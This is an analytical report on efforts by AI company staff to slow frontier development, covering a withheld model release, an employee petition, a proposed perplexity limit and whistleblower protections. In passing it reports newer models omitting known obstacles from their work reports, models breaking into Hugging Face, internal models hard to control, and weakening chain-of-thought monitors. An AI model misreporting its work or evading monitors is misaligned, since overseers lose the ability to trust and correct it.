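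Press reports differed on whether OpenAI had delayed or scrapped the model, and OpenAI's own descriptions also varied. The next day, Altman told CNBC that the company often builds a model, finds that it falls short, improves it and releases it later (杨, *Altman：GPT-6.1 Astra安全不达标*). He also said that the model was only slightly worse on some safety tests, that OpenAI had acted from an excess of caution, and that there was no big, frightening risk (reporter.gr, *Άλτμαν*). Seven weeks later, in a post on how it manages risk, OpenAI cited the decision as an example of how it was pacing its development. Both descriptions may be fair, but OpenAI played down the decision when people were worried about the model and emphasized it when it wanted credit for caution.

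OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the company's new frontier model for the hardest projects. Both models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this behavior under "Blocker Deception". It sounds similar to one of the faults that had kept GPT-6.1 off the market. The summary of results compares the new models with GPT-6 Astra, so it doesn't show how much OpenAI had fixed since GPT-6.1.

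Researchers had several advantages here that they won't always have. They could show that the model was worse than one already on sale, which is much easier than showing that it was dangerous. GPT-6 Astra had been out for less than a month, so customers weren't waiting for a replacement. The next Astra arrived within about seven weeks of the earliest date planned for GPT-6.1. The case is good evidence that staff can stop a release when the numbers are clear and the company loses little by stopping, but much weaker evidence about whether they could stop a training run that the company's future models depend on.

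### The Axios report of November 2026

A week after the GPT-6.2 launch, some insiders were asking for much more than a skipped release. On 24 November, Axios published an account by Mills based on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates at OpenAI and Anthropic. The sources said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had become difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. According to the account, many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely.

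Staff were debating whether to stop training new models or to keep future frontier models internal. Some thought a company could keep its models internal and still have a business selling products for science, mathematics or office work, without giving customers access to the models themselves. That might protect revenue, but it wouldn't make the models safer.

Several employees of frontier companies also complained that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and researchers feared executives would put profits ahead of safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and pointed to pretraining it had delayed. Neither reply addressed the complaint about executives. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* noted that the Axios story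 included no response from executives to the allegation about profits. Neither company announced a general halt to releases, and OpenAI had put a new version of GPT-6.2 Sol into ChatGPT the day before.

The Axios article is credible evidence that these debates are taking place, but it doesn't show how many people hold each view. Its two dozen sources are a lot for a news story but a small number compared with the thousands of employees at the two companies, and some of them work elsewhere. Axios didn't say how many were at each company or how many had used the models themselves. Worried employees are also more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter. Claims about astonishing secret models can help a company that sells AI, even when the person making them is sincerely frightened.

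There are still good reasons to take the sources seriously. Staff who speak to reporters about unreleased models can lose their jobs, so their anonymity doesn't suggest that they invented anything. People have also said similar things openly. Anthropic's alignment lead wrote in September that development was quickly becoming too fast "for us to keep safe", quoting Amodei's essay. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition for pacing. However, supporting a slower pace is a much weaker position than wanting all training to stop.

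The complaint that executives are out of touch is the hardest part to check from outside, but the companies could check it cheaply. Each board could commission an anonymous survey asking technical staff which runs or releases they would stop and why, then compare the answers with what the chief executive has told directors.

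## Public statements signed by staff

Staff who want AI companies to slow down can show their numbers by signing a public statement, without waiting for a board to survey them. On 28 July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, 1,134 employees of frontier AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", some giving only their employer's name.

### What the signers asked for

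*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is only a few sentences long. The signers warn that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people can understand or control it. They think society may need more time, but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They don't specify the tools, but any workable set would probably include ways to measure how fast models are improving and to check that a rival has stopped.

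The signers of the statement don't ask anything of their own employers. They don't call on OpenAI to stop a training run or on Anthropic to hold back a model, and signing doesn't commit anyone to refuse work. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network as saying that many of the signers he had talked to "don't want a pause" but want the option of one later, with a third party to support it.

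This modest request helps explain the long list of names. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that people could sign without believing it was time to slow down or agreeing on how bad the risks were. As a result, the total doesn't show how many signers would support a pause today.

### Who signed

The nonprofits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI supported the effort, according to The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a plain-text copy of the list made on launch day, shows 867 named and 267 anonymous signers. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) puts the total at 1,224 by the next day and 1,324 by 2 August, so most people had signed before the public saw the statement. Ilya Sutskever, who now runs Safe Superintelligence, had signed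 by 2 August.

Outsiders can check a named signer against a professional profile or the person's own posts, but they have to trust the organisers about anonymous signers. Neither Nolan nor The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* explains how the organisers confirmed where the anonymous signers worked. For the 2023 statement on extinction risk, the Center for AI Safety had signers verify their email addresses. A named signer may also appear under a pseudonym. An OpenAI employee known online as roon said he had signed with his real name, but the organisers thought his pseudonym was cooler.

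Andrew Trask compared the signatures with the number of employees each company had on LinkedIn, in figures that Mowshowitz quotes:

| Company | Signers in akrolsmir's copy | Signers that evening, by Trask's count | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google | 191 | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | not counted | not counted | unknown |

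These percentages are rough. Trask counted signers by searching the web page for each company's name, which could also pick up mentions in the comments. His headcount for Google seems to cover only Google DeepMind, but some signers work elsewhere in Google. All the headcounts include salespeople and recruiters, so the share among researchers could be much higher. Mowshowitz thinks far more than 4% of the biggest names signed. He also noticed that xAI was conspicuously missing.

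Seventy signers left public comments, and they disagree on many points. Leo Gao of OpenAI described "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". His colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown, or even an indefinite ban on AI development. But Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google warned that a badly planned attempt at pacing could do more harm than good. Sawyer signed because he would rather have a researched plan than one invented in a crisis. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his endorsement conflicted because he distrusts how any government might use technology this powerful.

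Some of the most useful comments are about the signers' own work. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, wrote that models were doing more of his team's engineering and experiment design every month, and that he didn't know how far this would go. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team there, wrote that safety teams have to rush every few months to prevent new risks. Swante Scholz of Google worried that his own company was contributing to the race. A director could follow up on any of these comments in an afternoon by meeting with the signer.

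### What a signature can do inside a company

A signature might help in at least four ways, and the evidence for them is uneven.

A signed statement can show colleagues how many people agree with them. The sociologist Mark Granovetter explained why this matters in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). Suppose each of 100 employees will speak up only after a certain number of others have. The first needs nobody else, the second needs one person, the third needs two, and so on up to 99. The first employee speaks, the second follows, and eventually all 100 have spoken. If the second employee needs two people instead of one, the first speaks and nobody follows, even though opinion in the company is almost identical. An organiser can avoid this by collecting signatures privately and publishing them together, so that nobody has to go first in public.

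Several signers had this effect in mind. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed partly to "establish common knowledge" that coordination might become necessary, so that people would know this and know that others knew it too. Some outsiders changed their minds, including the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who raised his estimate of the chance that the world would choose a more cautious path, largely because of the statement. But nobody seems to have measured whether company staff changed their view of what their colleagues thought. The numbers could also be discouraging, since a sceptical manager at OpenAI could point out that about 97% of the company hadn't signed.

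A long list may also protect the people on it. A company can dismiss one critic fairly easily, but dismissing 330 people would disrupt many projects. There seems to be no public case of a company punishing anyone for signing "Pacing the Frontier". This is weak evidence at OpenAI and Anthropic, because both endorsed the statement. Meta is a better test. The Next Web reports that Mark Zuckerberg complained that rival labs' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom" on the day Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed. Nearly a quarter of all signers withheld their names. Many of them may not have trusted the length of the list to protect them, though some may have wanted privacy. Signing also doesn't protect someone whom the company dismisses for another stated reason, as OpenAI did with three safety researchers in October.

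Signatures may also help a chief executive who already wants to slow down, who can tell investors that hundreds of valuable employees want the same thing. The timing is consistent with this, since Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman said the day after the launch that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI. However, Anthropic had already called in June for tools to pace development, and the Hugging Face break-in gave OpenAI a much more pressing reason to pause than a petition did. No executive has publicly credited the signatures with changing a decision.

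Finally, other people can quote a statement back at its signers. This would be more useful if the signers had promised something, but they only asked a government to support an effort, so they could start the largest training run in history without contradicting the statement. The public comments may be more useful because some of them are specific. Schulman, for example, wanted companies to start designing pacing mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved, so his colleagues can reasonably ask what Thinking Machines has designed.

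### The signers with power

Most signers lacked the authority to order what they were asking for. However, Dario Amodei can normally order a pause at Anthropic, and OpenAI's September guidelines give its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, a veto over RL runs. Two other senior executives, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic and Mark Chen of OpenAI, also signed. It is fair to ask what such executives are doing while they wait for the government help they requested.

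Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, about six weeks after signing. He wanted companies to share safety standards and to limit how fast AI advances without checks, according to a TechCrunch report cited in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). All of his proposals except embedded evaluators depended on the rest of the industry. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Anthropic later told investors in its prospectus that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". This is consistent with the essay, which did not promise that Anthropic would slow down alone.

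In the second part of the essay, on 30 November, Amodei went further than the request he had signed in July. Besides delaying a training run and proposing legislation, Anthropic said it would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Safety, security and alignment research are exempt. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, objects that Anthropic itself decides which research counts as safety. This is a serious weakness, because a better training method can easily serve both purposes. Still, Anthropic accepted this small sacrifice without waiting for its rivals.

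### Pachocki's proposed limit

On 22 November, Pachocki (2026) argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that companies should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and published OpenAI's scores as a first step.

A language model reads text in small pieces called tokens and gives a probability to each possible next one. Testers take text that the model hasn't trained on and look up the probability *p* that it gave to each token that actually came next. Over *N* tokens, the log-perplexity is

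*L* = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)

and the perplexity is *e* raised to the power *L*. A model that was always certain and right would score a log-perplexity of 0. Lower scores are better, and e⁻ᴸ gives the probability that the model typically assigned to the right token (strictly, the geometric mean).

OpenAI runs its main test on text from its own internal code. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs* gives the scores and the abilities that Pachocki associates with them. The middle columns here follow from the formula, assuming that OpenAI uses natural logarithms:

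| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What OpenAI saw or expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | GPT-3.5 held fluent conversations |
| 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | GPT-4 reasoned productively in writing |
| 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | A model began solving long-standing open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50% to 51% | New abilities that OpenAI can't predict and may not be testing for |

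The differences look tiny, but Pachocki worries that they aren't. Nobody knew in advance which ability would appear at which score, and he thinks AI-assisted research could bring many rapid advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. He therefore wants companies to commit to stopping at an agreed score until they can monitor their models well enough. One possible milestone for resuming is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour and are becoming less reliable.

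Mint's *Explained* lists several weaknesses in the measure that Pachocki admitted. The most serious is that perplexity does not capture most of what happens after pretraining. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable. A limit set just below GPT-4's score in 2023 would have allowed nearly all of that progress.

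Scores from different companies are also hard to compare, because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model splits a 1,000-byte file into 250 tokens and scores 0.8, while another splits it into 200 tokens and scores 1.0. The first looks better, but the total is 200 for both (250 × 0.8 and 200 × 1.0), so they predicted the file equally well. Dividing the total by bytes instead of tokens fixes this, but the test text may still suit one company's training data better than another's. A company close to the limit might also be able to make its model look worse on the test without making it less capable. An outside evaluator with a secret test set would make that harder.

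Microsoft published a comparable score of 0.819 for one of its models, using OpenAI's test with permission. Its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, praised the openness. But according to The Vanguard USA, neither Pachocki's post nor TechCrunch's account of it mentions another developer agreeing to a limit. Mowshowitz called on Anthropic to publish its scores too, though he acknowledged that securities law might make this difficult until 14 December, when the quiet period after the company's share offering ends.

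OpenAI hasn't bound itself either. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki set no first limit or date. The proposal also doesn't settle what the safety milestone is, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to a Reuters report cited in International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). The limit can't stop a training run until it has a number, and Pachocki could make the proposal much more convincing by naming the score at which he would use his own veto.

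Altman and Greg Brockman took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds, and they suggest that the first test should be whether people can monitor the model. This is close to Pachocki's proposal, but they also want to limit how smart AI becomes relative to people, even if it is perfectly aligned, because people may be unable to control something far beyond their understanding. Pachocki's limit would lift once monitoring improved, whereas theirs would also depend on how much people's own abilities had grown.

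Perplexity is a poor measure for that second kind of limit. Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that even fairly small language models predict the next token better than people do, so there is no useful human score for comparison. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that Altman himself called it a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot.

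### What earlier statements achieved

Employees have had more visible success when they asked their own company for one specific thing. In 2018 thousands of Google workers signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon project that used machine learning to analyse drone footage. About a dozen employees also reportedly resigned, which added to the pressure. Google let the contract expire and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons, as TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* recounts. But Google dropped the weapons pledge in February 2025, when the issue was getting far less attention.

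The 2023 statement on extinction risk called, in a single sentence, for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it together with leading academics, which made it hard to dismiss the risk as something only outsiders worried about. But the statement demanded no particular action, so none of the three companies had to change anything, and all of them went on to train much more powerful models.

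In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, went much further and called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that this would be safe and strong public support for it. The Center for AI Safety counted more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates, but no ban followed. The policy analyst Dean Ball criticised the statement for lacking detail on how a ban would work, while the writer Scott Alexander and others replied that a statement of consensus can motivate people to work out the details. Nine months later Ball, by then at OpenAI, signed "Pacing the Frontier" and said it would be negligent not to have a plan for how to slow down. His signature is a small point in favour of asking for a way to slow down before asking for a ban.

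Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed "We Will Not Be Divided" in 2026, after the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk for refusing to allow domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. They urged their own companies to refuse both too. They signed together because, they wrote, the government's strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand". OpenAI and Google were reportedly already negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had refused.

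| Statement | Demand | Signers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google letter on Project Maven, 2018 | Google should leave the project and stay out of warfare | Thousands of Google staff | Google let the contract expire; it dropped its pledge on weapons in 2025 |
| Extinction-risk statement, 2023 | Treat the risk as a global priority | Academics and company leaders | More public acceptance of the concern; no binding limit |
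| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Ban development until it is safe and the public agrees | More than 50,000 people | No ban |
| "We Will Not Be Divided", 2026 | Google and OpenAI should refuse certain military uses | Nearly 1,000 staff of the two companies | No clear effect on either company |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | The US should support tools for pacing AI | 1,324 staff by 2 August | Endorsements from OpenAI and Anthropic; proposals for limits, but no agreed one |

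Five cases can't prove much, but the Maven protesters had two advantages that the others lacked. Google could grant their request alone, and anyone could see whether it had. Researchers who want a particular training run stopped are in a similar position, so a letter to their own board may get them further than a letter to Washington. (Staff have also asked companies for protection when they speak out, as in the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter.)

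### What the critics say

Some critics think the signers were too timid. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligent AI could kill everyone, objected to their opening line that a better future "is not guaranteed". He wrote that experts disagree about whether the chance that AI destroys civilisation is 2–20% or over 90%, and that officials would immediately close a bridge if engineers disagreed about it in that way. Mowshowitz agrees that the wording is soft but defends it as the strongest that so many important people would sign. Both can be right, because readers would have learned more about each signer from a blunter statement, but fewer people would have signed it.

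Others suspect regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was responding to an essay by the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who later signed "Pacing the Frontier". Critics made a similar complaint about that statement. Capture is a real danger if pacing comes to mean expensive licences that only the largest companies can afford. But a shared limit at the frontier would mainly hold back the leaders and give everyone else time to catch up, so a company seeking a monopoly would have little reason to want one. OpenAI also signed a separate industry letter that July in favour of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Since the motives of a thousand signers are impossible to establish,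 legislators should judge each proposed rule by whom it would burden.

The complaint about publicity is stronger against companies than against staff. An anonymous engineer gains no fame from a signature, but a company that endorses a warning about its own technology looks powerful and responsible while giving up almost nothing. Tech Trenches makes this argument about Anthropic, whose shares rose about 7% on the morning that its training delay was in the news. The blogger concedes that index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise may have had little to do with safety. A company can answer this complaint by spending money or giving up an advantage. OpenAI did so to some extent when it published its perplexity scores, because competitors can now see how far ahead it is.

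The former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky made the bluntest objection: "It is their company. They could just stop." The usual reply is that AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each does better by racing whatever the other does, but both would do better if neither raced. With made-up payoffs, a company's choices might look like this:

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
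|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 3 | 1 |
| Company races | 4 | 2 |

Racing earns a company one extra point in either column, so both companies race and get 2, although each would get 3 if neither raced. If an agreement gives inspectors a probability *q* of catching a company that races, and the penalty is *F* points, racing leaves the company worse off when *q* × *F* is greater than 1. With a penalty of 4, inspectors would have to catch racing companies more than a quarter of the time. The signers are in effect asking the government to help raise *q* and *F*. No company can do this by itself, and antitrust law discourages companies from arranging it privately.

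This is a good reply for an engineer, but only a partial one for Amodei or Altman. A company with a lead can give up some of it, and both have shown that they can manage a pause of several weeks. The payoffs also depend on what executives believe. If a chief executive thinks the next model has a substantial chance of escaping control, racing may no longer be worth 4, or even 1, and the company should stop regardless of what its rival does. Executives who say that the danger is extreme but that they can't stop alone need to explain why stopping alone wouldn't reduce it. Their best answer is that a less careful company would build the same model a few months later. That may be true, but the argument gets weaker as their lead gets longer.

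The economist Christian Catalini similarly asked why China would wait if American companies slowed down. The signers asked for an international effort because China might not wait. Ball thinks an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to start with. Alex Zhao of OpenAI was more worried, writing that coordination among American companies might be straightforward but that an arms race with China could push everyone into terrible risks.

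Finally, nobody elected these employees. They are a small, well-paid group, and the signers aren't representative even of their own companies. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI answered in his comment that the public should decide the pace of progress democratically, and that it can't do so without information that only the companies have. A poll released with the 2025 superintelligence statement also suggests some public support. It found that about two in three American adults opposed creating superintelligence at least until someone proved it safe, although the statement's supporters had an interest in that result. The lack of a mandate would be a serious problem if staff claimed the right to decide for everyone how fast AI should advance, but it is a weak argument against asking an elected government to prepare.

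## Raising a concern, resigning and whistleblowing

A public statement does little for an employee who objects to one particular training run. Suppose a researcher has told her manager, with evidence, that the next RL run is dangerous, and the manager has refused to stop it. She can take the objection higher inside the company, go to a regulator or a reporter, or resign. Her protection depends largely on whether the run breaks a law, and the run may well be legal.

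### The gap in the law

Ordinary whistleblower law protects people who report lawbreaking. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that California's general statute bars employers from punishing an employee for reporting a suspected violation to a government agency, a superior, or a colleague with the authority to correct it. But hardly any law limits how dangerous a training run may be. Unlike someone reporting a leaking chemical tank, an employee who thinks a model will escape its test environment usually can't name a rule that has been broken.

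California narrowed the gap with SB 53, which also requires large developers to publish a safety framework. Any employee can report a breach of SB 53 itself, such as a company concealing a serious safety incident that it had to report within 15 days, making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, or ignoring its published framework.

A smaller group, called covered employees, can also report a danger that breaks no law. The law defines them as employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". LawAI thinks this probably includes most people whose work relates to AI safety, but a court could narrow it to the part of the safety team that works on catastrophes. Contractors are not covered, although companies often hire them to test models.

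The danger must also involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must cause it by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. New York, by comparison, protects warnings about significant harm to even one person.

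California's list includes cyberattacks by unsupervised agents, but an OpenAI employee who had foreseen the Hugging Face break-in would also have needed reasonable cause to expect a billion dollars of damage or dozens of casualties. An accurate prediction of the break-in probably wouldn't have met that threshold. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) use the same incident to argue that federal law leaves such an employee just as unsure of protection.

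An Anthropic employee who reports a breach of the company's compliance framework is reporting lawbreaking, but one who reports a breach of its separate Responsible Scaling Policy may not be, unless the company has also misled the public about it. OpenAI's two documents raise the same problem, so staff at either company have reason to check which document contains the broken promise before reporting it.

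If a company retaliates anyway, the state can fine it up to $10,000 per violation, a trivial sum for a company of this size. A lawsuit is more of a deterrent, because the employee can seek damages and a court order, and much of the burden of proof shifts to the employer. Employees need that shift because retaliation is hard to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said she had sexually discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody could prove that such a dismissal was retaliation.

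### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a US Senate bill sponsored by three Republicans and three Democrats, would set a much lower threshold for protection. It would protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, with no minimum number of deaths. It would also cover contractors and former staff, and stop companies from forcing these disputes into private arbitration.

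Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The Senate failed to open debate on the defence bill in July because of a dispute about Iran and military spending, as MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports. In late September Grassley tried to pass his own bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. His bill was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

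Congress could also weaken the protection that California staff already have. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that a House package would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. An early draft of the package included whistleblower terms, so staff protection would depend on which terms remained after the negotiations.

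The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others have lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets. But Anthropic publicly supported SB 53, which contains some whistleblower protections.

### From the manager to the press

A researcher whose manager has refused to pause a run should put the objection in writing, naming the run, the test result, what she wants stopped and by when. California law protects that message if it reports a suspected violation of law, or if she is a covered employee describing a catastrophic danger, but it doesn't protect a general complaint that the schedule is reckless. At this stage she mainly risks a poor review or a transfer to less interesting work, and she would have trouble tracing either to the message.

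She can then go to whoever has formal power over the run. At OpenAI this is the head of safety, who can veto RL runs, and at Anthropic it is the Responsible Scaling Officer. SB 53 protects covered employees who report to a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem, so she keeps the same protection. Going to this person is probably the most useful step on the list, because one person can act on the concern the same day. However, that person may already have approved the run and would then have to admit a mistake.

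SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel. The company must update the person who made a report every month and give its officers and directors a summary every quarter, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). Quarterly summaries are too slow for a training run, because a report that arrives just after one summary could take three months to reach the directors, and the company may have released the model by then.

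Anonymity doesn't protect people on small teams very well. If only six people saw a test result, a report that cites it must have come from one of them. LawAI also found that the law requires only good faith to use the reporting channel, but "reasonable cause" to win a retaliation claim. An employee who files an honest but weak report may therefore have no claim if their name gets out.

She can write to directors herself. At OpenAI she would address the Safety and Security Committee, and at Anthropic the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust. A director probably counts as a person with authority over her, but a trustee might not, because trustees can't give orders to management. She also risks angering every executive between her and the board.

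If the board does nothing, an employee can report her concern to California's attorney general or a federal authority. The law protects her best when she does this, and OpenAI acknowledges that its employees have a right to report to government agencies. But her report may not stop the training run. LawAI finds that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks.

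Staff at listed companies can also rely on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed after the Enron scandal. It protects employees who report suspected securities fraud to a supervisor, a federal regulator or Congress. Anthropic's staff clearly gained this protection when the company listed in November. The Act would help an employee who believed Anthropic had misled investors about a model's safety, but not one who thought the company had disclosed the danger accurately and gone ahead anyway.

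SB 53 does not include reporters among the people who may receive a protected report. An employee who leaks to one can lose her job and be sued for disclosing confidential information. Former staff can face legal action too. After Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy at Facebook, wrote a book criticizing the company, it used an arbitration clause in her contract to bar her from promoting it.

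Most people seem to try the press last. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, by a journalist who covered the Snowden leaks, says almost all whistleblowers first tried an official channel and failed. *Call on AI Companies* cites Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) data showing that three-quarters of the people who won whistleblower awards had first raised their concerns internally. Executives have therefore usually had a chance to hear about a danger before they read about it in the newspaper.

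A researcher who resigns can no longer be fired, but she still has to keep the company's secrets. She also loses her unvested shares, which she hasn't yet worked long enough to own. Until May 2024, people leaving OpenAI could lose their vested shares too.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI used to ask departing employees to sign a release promising never to criticise the company or reveal that the promise existed. If they refused to sign, or signed and later broke the promise, OpenAI could cancel their vested equity, which for some people was most of what they owned. The company could also exclude former staff from the occasional sales in which they could turn their equity into cash, so any equity they kept might be worth nothing in practice.

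Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from his AI governance job at OpenAI in April 2024 and refused to sign the company's exit agreement. According to Sayidali and colleagues, he put nearly $2 million at risk. Vox published the agreement's terms on 17 May. Sam Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he hadn't known about the provision allowing it to do so, and that he was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI broad powers to take back equity.

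Within a week of the first article, OpenAI backed down and told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, so Kokotajlo kept his. It also released them from their promise not to criticise the company, unless the promise was mutual.

Altman's point that the company had never used the power is a weak defence, because if the threat kept people quiet, none of them would have lost money. The secrecy clause also kept staff who were considering resigning from learning the terms until they had to decide.

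In July, whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate whether OpenAI's agreements had also required staff to seek permission before talking to regulators. OpenAI said it had never tried to bar such disclosures, and published its whistleblowing policy that October. Anthropic, which had also used non-disparagement terms with some departing staff, said that summer that it would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns.

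### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 others published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven of the signers were current or former OpenAI employees and two had worked at Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously. They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower law was no help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

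1. A company won't make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested money.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to take these concerns to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support a culture of open criticism and let staff raise these concerns in public too, as long as they protect trade secrets.
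4. It won't retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

OpenAI had largely conceded the first principle before the letter was published. SB 53 now requires part of the second, an internal reporting channel, but not a channel to an independent organisation. Outsiders cannot easily judge whether companies follow the third.

No frontier company seems to have accepted the fourth principle, understandably, since it would let an employee decide when the other processes had failed and then publish information that a competitor or a hostile government would like to have. But the signers accepted that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process, once one existed. A company that dislikes the fourth principle can therefore make it nearly irrelevant by building a process that works.

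OpenAI continues to distinguish between raising a concern and revealing trade secrets. That is reasonable in principle, but evidence of danger in an unreleased model is nearly always confidential. OpenAI said it dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni for mishandling sensitive information. Outsiders can't tell whether that is a fair description, and colleagues with a worrying test result can't easily tell what they are allowed to do with it.

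### What the companies' policies cover

The latest comparison across companies dates from November 2025. In survey answers published in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), OpenAI pointed to a public policy, xAI and Anthropic said they had private ones, and the Chinese developer Z.ai skipped the questions. Anthropic published its policy the following month, and both it and OpenAI have since revised theirs. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a Berlin group, has assessed the two public policies separately.

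| Company | Is the policy public? | Can staff report a breach of the safety framework? | Who hears a safety report |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, since October 2024; revised January 2026 | Yes, as one of several kinds of safety concern | Compliance staff, subject experts, senior leaders and possibly the Safety and Security Committee |
| Anthropic | Yes, since December 2025; revised March 2026 | Yes, and the policy covers little else | The Responsible Scaling Officer, or a director if the report concerns the officer (2025 text) |
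| xAI | No, as of November 2025 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Google DeepMind | No, as of late 2025 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Meta | No, as of late 2025 | Unknown | Unknown |

OpenAI's policy is the broader of the two public ones. It treats AI safety as a separate category, and AIWI lists violations of the Preparedness Framework, unsafe model outputs and gaps in red-teaming among its examples. A researcher can therefore report a badly designed test without proving that anyone broke a rule. AIWI had worried that OpenAI's lawyers, who would defend the company in a dispute, were too involved in handling complaints. AIWI thinks the company has partly fixed this by giving compliance staff the central role, but it couldn't tell whether the subject experts who review safety reports come from inside or outside the company.

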